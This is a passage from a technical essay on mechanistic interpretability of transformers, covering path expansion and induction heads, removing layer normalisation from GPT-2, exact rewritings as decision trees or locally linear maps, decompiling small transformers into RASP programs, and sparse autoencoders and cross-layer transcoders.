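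The result complicates the definition of understanding proposed by Sharkey and colleagues, which covers both predicting a network's behaviour and using that knowledge to achieve practical goals. In these experiments, the same change made people better at prediction but worse at one important example of a practical goal. A researcher who wants to show that a notation improves understanding therefore has to specify the task. The black-box group also had less information than the others, so the comparison does not test two notations that carry the same information. None of these experiments used tensor diagrams or asked anyone to work out what a trained neural network had learned.

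### A radio and a microchip

Two well-known biology papers discuss the broader question of whether a science can stall for lack of a good notation. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists who have never learned electronics trying to repair a broken radio. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stop the music. They publish many papers but may still be unable to fix the radio, particularly if every part is present and one is set to the wrong value.

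An engineer could fix a broken radio with the help of a circuit diagram. The diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, so any trained engineer can read it and calculate what the radio should do. Lazebnik complains that biologists instead draw arrows between named molecules, which is too vague to support a calculation, and he blames their slow progress on the lack of a formal language. Marshall and colleagues found similar habits in drawings of neural networks. Unlike a biological system, however, a neural network already has an exact description in its code and weights, even when the drawing in the paper is vague.

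Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a case much closer to a trained network. They simulated a 1970s processor while it ran three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor, and they tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how the chip works. One method was to remove transistors one at a time, as in an ablation. Some removals stopped one game but not the other two, even though a transistor is only a switch and no part of the chip was specific to a game. This result could mislead a researcher into thinking that those transistors were responsible for that game. The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none recovered the chip's organisation.

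This is a problem for Lazebnik's diagnosis, because a complete wiring list is precise and formal but wasn't enough for understanding the chip. An engineer understands the chip because they can group the transistors into logic gates, the gates into adders and registers, and those into a machine that carries out instructions. A radio's circuit diagram helps engineers because its symbols stand for parts whose behaviour they already know. But Jonas and Kording tested methods of analysis and did not give people the same chip in two notations, so their study doesn't show that notation is unimportant. Once someone has identified an adder, they can reason about it much more easily with a symbol than with a list of its transistors.

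Interpretability researchers also have a complete wiring list, but no designer can tell them which groups of weights belong together. They have to find the groups themselves, and writing the same parts in a new notation won't identify those groups.

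## What does rewriting a transformer's algebra reveal?

Researchers can start with algebra if they want better parts than the ones in a network's code. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues multiplied some of a transformer's weight matrices together and expanded the results into sums. The rewritten network computes the same outputs from different parts, some of which people can read directly. They studied very small models, with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

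### Where a head looks and what it moves

Suppose the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with vectors of length 64, as in the smallest GPT-2. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which produce the queries, keys and values, are then 64 × 768, and the output matrix W_O is 768 × 64. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. Apart from a fixed division by 8, the score for how well position i matches position j is

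(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

W_Q and W_K affect the score only through the product in brackets, the query-key matrix W_QK, which determines where the head looks. Softmax turns the scores into proportions Aᵢⱼ, and the head adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

W_O(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ

Here W_V and W_O affect the head's output only through their product, the output-value matrix W_OV. This matrix determines what information the head moves from the positions it attends to.

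The separate matrices contain arbitrary choices that the products don't, because we can apply any invertible 64 × 64 matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys without changing the products. The value of a single number in a key may therefore be an accident of training.

Both products are 768 × 768, but their rank, the number of independent directions in their output, is at most 64. A smaller case shows why. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the head has one, with W_V = (1, 2) and W_O a column containing 3 and 0. The inputs (2, 1) and (0, 2) both give a value of 4 and an output of (12, 0). The head can't distinguish them, and its output always lies along one direction, so W_OV has rank 1.

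In the full-size head, W_V maps 768 numbers to 64, so W_OV has rank at most 64. At least 704 independent directions in the residual stream therefore have no effect on what the head moves. The same limit applies to W_QK, because each score is the dot product of two 64-dimensional vectors.

The products are easier to analyse but slower to run. Applying W_V and then W_O to one token takes 98,304 multiplications, while applying W_OV takes 589,824.

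### From tokens to tokens

W_QK and W_OV still act on the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues solved this by following each path through the network from an input token to an output logit, a method they call path expansion. Both ends of every path correspond to tokens, which people can read.

The simplest transformer has no layers. The embedding matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns this vector into logits. If tᵢ is a list with a 1 for the token at position i and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, the logits are W_U W_E tᵢ. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows the current one. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". The product W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, as the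 path that bypasses all the layers.

A model with one layer of heads adds their outputs before unembedding. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)tⱼ

where h runs over the heads. Each matrix in the second part is a table with a row and a column for every token. It shows how much looking at one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A second table for each head, W_EᵀW_QKW_E, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. Together they describe triples called skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. For instance, if "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head may raise the logit of "mind".

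Reading the tables revealed a type of mistake. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In the head's query-key table, which holds the attention scores, "in" and "at" both attend to "keep". In its output-value table, which holds the effects on the logits, "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Those effects don't depend on the current token, so a single head can't link "in" only with "mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, although they picked the more interesting ones as examples and did not measure how much they harm the predictions. A reader can predict the mistake from the weights without running the model, which is the kind of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues ask for.

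Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity to copy earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 copying heads out of 12 by checking the eigenvalues of the output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. They acknowledge that this test isn't conclusive, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

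The main difficulty is the size of the tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Even an entry of zero can be misleading, because another head may have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database, since each step of the computation is understandable but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

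### Two heads that continue a pattern

In a two-layer model, the output of first-layer heads can affect the values, queries or keys of second-layer heads. If it affects the values, the two heads act like a single "virtual" head with output-value matrix W_OV²W_OV¹, where the superscripts give the layer. For example, two heads that each look one token back can together move information two positions forward. Changes to the queries or keys alter where the second head looks, which makes more complicated behaviour possible. An induction head, the two-head circuit that continues a repeated pattern, depends on the first head's output changing the second head's keys.

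Suppose the text is "Mrs Okafor waved as Mrs" and each word is one token. The steps are as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head at "Okafor" looks back one position and adds information about "Mrs". If e stands for a token's embedding, the residual stream there becomes e(Okafor) + W_OV¹e(Mrs).
2. In the second layer, the head at the second "Mrs" compares its query with every key. Its score for "Okafor" includes the term e(Mrs)ᵀ(W_QK²W_OV¹)e(Mrs), which compares "Mrs" with "Mrs". If the product in brackets scores each token highly with itself, this term is large.
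3. The second head therefore looks mainly at "Okafor", and its output-value matrix raises the logit of "Okafor" as the next token.

Suppose the matching term adds 4 to the score for "Okafor" and the scores for the other four positions are 0. Since e⁴ is about 55, "Okafor" receives about 55/59, or 93 per cent, of the attention. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data, because the head only has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. If there is no previous occurrence, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

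To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a trained model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though statistics about which words usually follow others were useless here. The eigenvalues of the matrix products for matching and copying were also strongly positive, as the explanation predicts.

The real circuit was more complex than the minimal one. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their diagram of how the heads interact. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that looks at the last several tokens. The correction did not change the basic mechanism, and they report that in large models, too, many induction heads rely on a head that looks back one token.

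### Trillions of paths

Path expansion produces too many terms in deeper models. If an analyst holds the attention proportions fixed, each layer with H heads has 1 + H routes, one through each head and one that bypasses them all. An attention-only model with L layers then has (1 + H)ᴸ paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths, of which 1 is direct, 24 pass through a single head and 144 pass through two heads. Twelve layers of 12 heads give about 2.3 × 10¹³ paths. The attention scores also need their own expansions.

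Many paths may be unimportant, and researchers can sometimes measure them together instead of one by one. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model several times, each time feeding saved head outputs back in so that information could pass through one more head. The difference in prediction error gave the combined contribution of all the two-head paths, which was very small in this model. But the method gives only a total for each path length, and longer paths may matter more in deeper models.

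A bigger obstacle is the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Their nonlinearity stops the expansion, because a neuron's output can't be split into separate contributions from each term in its input. In a one-layer transformer, an analyst can still expand the input to each neuron to see which tokens push it up or down, directly or through a head, and can also see which logits the neuron raises. With several MLP layers, the output of one layer passes through the neurons of the next, and each step is hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to unrelated things.

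Layer normalisation causes a subtler problem. It subtracts the average from the numbers in the residual stream and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so each component affects the scale of all the others. For example, the vector (3, −3) has a standard deviation of 3 and becomes (1, −1). If one head contributed (2, −2) of the original vector, it seems responsible for two thirds of the result when we keep the scale fixed. But without the head, the remaining (1, −1) has a standard deviation of 1 and stays (1, −1), so removing the head doesn't change the result.

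### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Since algebra can't remove this division, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues retrained existing models to work without it in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average at the time of removal. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they made the replacement one block at a time and trained the model briefly after each. They also added a training penalty for variation in the standard deviation between positions. The whole process took between 300 and 800 training steps, depending on the model's size.

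The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the loss on web text, where lower is better. As a control, Baroni and colleagues gave each model the same amount of extra training with its layer normalisation intact.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Extra training only | Without layer normalisation | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
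| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so an increase of 0.025 means that probability typically drops by about 2.5 per cent. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

Removing layer normalisation caused serious failures on some texts. On the Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the XL model without it had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of texts caused the high average, but the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). When Baroni and colleagues excluded texts containing tokens that never occur in the web data, removal again raised the loss by only 0.025.

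The retrained models are easier to analyse in one respect. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct contribution to a logit, excluding its effects through later layers, and normally treats the scale in the last layer normalisation as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates for attention heads were off by 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. In the model without layer normalisation, the error was zero. But attribution patching, a fast way of estimating the effect of swapping an activation for its value on another text, was no more accurate than before. Other nonlinearities are therefore probably responsible for its errors, which many researchers had blamed on layer normalisation.

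The retrained models are new networks that no longer do everything the originals do. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues identified three neurons that help regulate how confident the predictions are. Ablating them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the retrained one, which was also overconfident. An explanation of how the retrained model handles uncertainty would therefore be wrong about the original.

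### Exact rewritings that explain little

Some exact rewritings do cover nonlinearities. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once this pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula. All inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. A decision tree can find the right region by checking one neuron at a time, then apply that region's formula.

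Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, carried out this conversion on a small network trained to compute x². The network had four neurons with a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into zero. Four neurons with two states each give a tree with 16 endings, but many are impossible, such as the case where x is below −1.16 but not below 0.32. After removing the redundant checks, Aytekin was left with five formulas:

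| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a good explanation of the network. For an input of 2 it gives 4.11, close to the correct answer of 4. For an input of 10, far outside the training range of −2.5 to 2.5, it gives 31.87 instead of 100. The uneven boundaries also show that the network never learned that x and −x have the same square.

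Converting a network into a tree quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. According to Aytekin, a first layer with 64 neurons already leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, before any pruning. Conversely, Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings. The conversion therefore makes the description of the network much longer.

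Aytekin claims that any neural network is equivalent to a decision tree, but with smooth activation functions the tree has infinitely many branches. Aytekin also treats normalisation as a linear step that can be merged into the weights after training. That is true of batch normalisation, which by then uses fixed averages, but not of the layer normalisation in transformers.

Better software doesn't necessarily make the trees readable. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster exact conversion but warn that the results are "possibly too complex to understand", because each check can combine many input features. They also expect scaling problems with images. They use the trees to calculate how much each input feature matters. Common methods of estimating this gave different answers, and in test cases with a known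 answer, only the exact conversion gave that answer. An exact rewriting can therefore be useful for checking other methods even if nobody can read it.

A different kind of exact rewriting applies to a large language model's computation on one particular text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, turns that computation into matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector. Golden tested this on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In high-precision arithmetic the relative error was about one in a million, so the rewriting is exact apart from rounding.

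Golden freezes part of each nonlinearity. The common activation function Swish, for example, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 makes the function linear and still gives the right output for 2, but for −2 it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Golden does the same with attention proportions and layer normalisation. The resulting matrices are valid only for the text that produced them, so Golden has to compute a new set for each text, even a very similar one, whereas a ReLU network's matrices stay valid across a region of similar inputs.

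Being exact for a single input is also a very weak requirement, because some matrix meets it for any function and any nonzero input. Suppose a network turns (2, 0) into (6, 4). The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (2, 0) reproduces this, but so does the matrix with rows (3, 5) and (2, −7), and we can't infer the network's output for (0, 2) from either. The case for Golden's matrices therefore depends on their derivation from the network's own operations and on whether they contain readable structure.

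For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of what each token's matrix does, and some of them correspond to plausible next words such as "most", or to words about bridges and local geography. But the matrices are large. In a model with 3 billion parameters, each one has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million numbers. The analyst also has to run the model on a text to get its matrices, so they can't be used to predict what the model will do with a new text.

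The tables for an attention-only model are more useful because they don't depend on the text. A reader who knows that "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" can apply this to sentences the model has never processed. But nobody reads all 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest ones and summarised the rest with eigenvalues, which is no longer an exact description.

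## Can a trained transformer be turned back into a readable program?

The tables that Elhage and colleagues read off an attention-only model show how each head treats every pair of tokens. A reader still has to work out the procedure that the heads carry out together, which a short program would make explicit. Ordinary programming languages are a poor fit, because their programs can repeat a step until some condition holds, while a transformer runs through the same series of layers every time. Some researchers have therefore turned to a language whose few operations match those of a transformer.

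### Select, aggregate and elementwise operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the programming language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on sequences with one value for each position in the text, such as the tokens or the position numbers. The select operation compares positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, the aggregate operation then averages the values at the positions selected for it. Elementwise operations apply a function to each position separately.

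For example, suppose a text has positions 0, 1 and 2, with values 10, 20 and 30. If position 0 selects all positions numbered below 1, it selects only itself, and aggregate returns 10. If position 1 selects all positions below 0, it selects nothing, and aggregate returns 0. If position 2 selects all positions below 2, it selects positions 0 and 1, and aggregate returns the average of their values, 15. According to *Tracr* (2023), a select and an aggregate together roughly correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations to an MLP.

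Reversing a text takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

In "hey", position 0 copies the letter at position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which is "y". Position 1 copies its own letter, "e", and position 2 copies "h", so the result is "yeh".

Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, so researchers already know the network's algorithm. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained modified transformers under constraints that let them convert the trained model into a program automatically. Neither method explains a transformer trained in the usual way.

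A RASP program for a task shows only that a transformer could solve it that way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. A trained network might use any of these methods or none. Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with the attention patterns of trained transformers, and the similarity varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the patterns for reversal matched only partially.

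*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. If the transformer handles longer inputs because it has learned that program, researchers should be able to extract it.

### From weights to 16 million lines

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for translating a trained transformer into a readable program. The program is written in D-RASP (decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP in which `select` produces scores and `aggregate` applies softmax to them, as an attention head does. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, each variable holds a list with a 1 for the current token or position number and a 0 for all the others.

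The translation works for transformers built like GPT-2, as long as a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to meet this condition. Huang and colleagues instead looked for fixed scales that leave the trained model's predictions nearly unchanged.

The rest resembles path expansion. The input to the first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so each attention score is a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line with its own matrix. Two aggregate lines then collect the tokens and positions that the head attends to. An MLP still can't be expanded because it is nonlinear, so it becomes an elementwise operation that contains the original function. Project lines convert the variables into logits. If the condition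 on layer normalisation holds exactly, the program computes the same outputs as the transformer.

The trouble is its length. For a model with one layer and four heads, the count is as follows:

1. Each head needs four select lines and two aggregate lines, which makes 24 lines.
2. The heads create eight new variables. With `token` and `pos` there are now ten, and splitting the MLP into a separate operation for each adds 10 lines and ten more variables.
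3. Each of the 20 variables needs a project line.
4. A constant term and the final prediction take one line each.

This comes to 56 lines. In a model with four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, reaching 2,000 by the start of the fourth. Each head in the fourth layer needs 4 million select lines to compare every variable with itself and all the others. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

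### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten a program by putting a gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate passes on a constant instead of the connection's usual value, which is a form of ablation. They then train the gates and constants with one penalty for open gates and another for changes in the model's predictions. They never have to write out the full program, because they start with connections between whole heads and MLPs and expand only the ones whose gates stay open. Each of these initial connections stands for many lines of the program.

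They also try to replace the learned matrices and functions with entries from a library of simple primitives. One primitive, written `k==q`, makes each token attend to copies of itself, and another, `k==q-1`, makes each position attend to the one before it.

Huang and colleagues judge a program successful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs for which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. The full translation is an exact rewriting of the model, but the short program is a replacement model that may disagree with the original on up to one input in ten.

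One task was to name the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model on it, with translations of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "banana". With a marker at the start and another at the end, it has eight tokens.

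Line 1 has an empty list of selectors (`s=[]`), so the last position gives equal attention to all eight tokens. Averaging their lists gives each token's share, which is 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", 1/8 for "b" and 1/8 for each marker. Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post with the same title as the paper that `a1` in effect holds the letter counts.

Line 2 passes the share of each letter to the logit of the same letter (`inp==out`) and ignores the markers. The primitive also multiplies each share by 10,000, so the logits are 3,750 for "a", 2,500 for "n" and 1,250 for "b". Line 3 turns the logits into probabilities, and the probability of "a" is almost 1.

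The program matched the one-layer model on 99 per cent of inputs and the four-layer model on 100 per cent, to the nearest per cent. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points. After pruning, these had seven different patterns of connections, but all ten gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head performs an operation. The program always picks the most frequent letter, so it can't explain the models' mistakes. On strings of 101 to 150 letters, the original one-layer model was right 98.4 per cent of the time.

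### What the other programs look like

Another program determines which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, where "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one and at most four may be open at once. It averages all the tokens so far and applies one elementwise operation to the result. It allows another "a" only if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket in a string of that length. After "aaaa", the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference between the first two is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so another bracket may not open. After "aaaab", the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the difference of 3/6 is less than 4/6, so one more may open.

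The method recovered an induction head from a transformer trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. A circuit diagram of the same behaviour would have to connect the prediction to every position where the matching token might occur, and it would apply only to strings of one length. The program covers all positions and lengths with a single select line.

Not every program is as easy to read as these. Primitives replaced only 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of project operations and 19 per cent of MLP operations in the published programs. The rest keep learned matrices or functions, which readers have to study through heat maps or sample inputs. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one of them uses a matrix with at least 22,500 entries, because it compares 150 numbers with one another. A reader can summarise this matrix by saying that each number attends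 mainly to the next larger numbers in the list, but the program's description length is still much greater than its five lines suggest.

Replacing matrices with primitives can also make a program less faithful. It lowered the match from 94 to 86 per cent in one program for counting, and from 92 to 80 per cent in a program that finds the majority in three interleaved strings. Both final versions fall below the 90 per cent mark, although the average over all the decompiled models was 95 per cent.

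### Do readable models generalise better?

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the formal languages, the model had to list the symbols that could come next. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens. A model counted as length-generalising if it was right on at least 90 per cent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. In the table, a task counts as generalising if at least one model trained on it did.

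| | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalising | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not generalising | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not generalising | 3 | 0 |

Models trained on the same task followed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues could decompile a two-layer model that copied strings without repeated tokens and was 99.1 per cent accurate on the longest inputs. They couldn't decompile a larger, four-layer model, which was just as accurate on inputs of the lengths used in training but got none of the longest inputs right.

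Huang and colleagues conclude that the models that work at any length are also the ones that yield short programs, because both depend on having learned a short general procedure. They think a model that relies on many special cases will do neither. They therefore treat failures to extract a short program as evidence about the models, though they accept that the method could sometimes miss one that exists.

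However, the method may be responsible for more of the failures than this suggests. In all five languages where the model generalised but could not be decompiled, the method failed because no fixed scale could replace layer normalisation. One of the five was the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Replacing the four in the depth-four rule with a three gives a short program for depth three, so either this model solved the task in another way or the method missed the program. The failure on another of the five supports Huang and colleagues, because theory predicts that this language has no program in a RASP dialect linked to length generalisation, and the model's perfect score may be due to easy test strings.

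The failures among non-generalising models are also hard to interpret. The addition model was right only half the time even at the training lengths, so it had not learned the task. A program also had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where the model's answers were mostly wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage of pruning on six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed at longer ones, requiring a match only up to 50 tokens. Three passed the 90 per cent threshold. The other three still had a match of almost zero, which suggests that a network can give correct answers by a method that no short program captures, or at least none that this procedure can find.

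The link between generalising and being decompilable was weaker when Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting points for each of the eight generalising tasks. For the interleaved majority task, they decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised. For copying strings in which only pairs of tokens are unique, all ten models generalised, but the researchers could decompile only seven. So in these experiments generalisation makes a readable program much more likely, but neither guarantees the other.

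### From single tasks to language models

The models in these experiments had one to four layers, at most four heads per layer and a residual stream of at most 256 dimensions. Each had learned a single task. They also used absolute positions, meaning each position number has its own learned vector. Most recent language models encode positions differently.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple RASP program, because its training text covers so much grammar and knowledge of the world. Sun and Toneva likewise note that a complete symbolic algorithm for predicting the next token is difficult to write down. Huang and colleagues have not tested whether a language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs, but they consider it plausible because induction heads, which occur in real language models, do the same thing as the copying program.

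Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with real language models, but their programs predict only where each head attends. They recorded each head's attention on simple stories and gave a summary to another language model, which wrote a Python program to predict the pattern from the text alone. This cost about $150 and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

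Hayes and colleagues scored a program by comparing the real and predicted proportions of attention for every pair of tokens. They added up the smaller of the two proportions and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two tokens and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. When they chose the best program in the library for each head, the average score was 79 per cent for Llama-3B. For GPT-2, they give 69 per cent in the main text and 61 per cent in an appendix.

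For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one written for a different head. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, so a very simple program gets a high score. A program may therefore score highly by matching behaviour that many heads share, without capturing what is particular to one of them.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' attention patterns in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly fell until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

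Deleting the heads often did no more harm than replacing them with programs, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that the programs capture what those heads do. On the multiple-choice questions, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted. Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and by that measure the programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. The programs therefore preserve something useful, but Hayes and colleagues go too far in claiming that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads.

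Even a perfect score would leave much of the model unexplained. The programs predict where a head attends, but the model's original weights still determine what information the head moves and what the MLPs do with it. The programs may also reach the right attention pattern by different steps than the head does. For example, they can call standard software for analysing grammar, whereas a head has only the vectors that earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

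## How much of a large model can be described through learned features?

The programs of Hayes and colleagues predict the attention patterns of heads but leave out the MLPs. To describe what MLPs do in a large model, researchers usually train a second network to find features in the model's activations. The description is only approximate, but the method works on far larger models than decompiling does. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using it on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

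### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. The encoder turns the vector x into a list of feature activations f, most of which are zero. The decoder turns this list back into a vector x̂ that should be close to x. In the version that *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses to compare language models, the two steps come to

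f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training sets both matrices and both bias vectors, often with the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose x has two dimensions and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the description with two features and 0.5 for the one with a single feature, so training favours the single feature. Describing superposition requires a dictionary like this one, with more directions than x has dimensions.

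The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate how strongly a feature is present, because lowering the activation from 5 to 4.95 adds only 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

An SAE learns its features without supervision. Researchers label them afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which each feature is most active.

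### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how an MLP computes new features from them. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations in the first three layers, the prediction for the third MLP is

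ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where W₁₃ converts first-layer features into third-layer output, and so on. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a penalty of λ tanh(c‖w‖a) for each feature. Here a is the feature's activation, w contains everything the feature writes, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. Including ‖w‖ prevents the transcoder from escaping the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every output weight.

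The Anthropic researchers trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Letting features write to several layers made the explanations shorter. In the 18-layer model, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps, versus 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version used only features from the first layer.

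But the shorter path may be less faithful. The single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. This may well happen in the original model, but the cross-layer graph does not show it.

### From features to a graph

With transcoders in place of all the MLPs, small errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model:

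1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention proportions and the scaling factors in its layer normalisation. They keep both fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. As with Golden's matrices, the match doesn't show that the steps are right.

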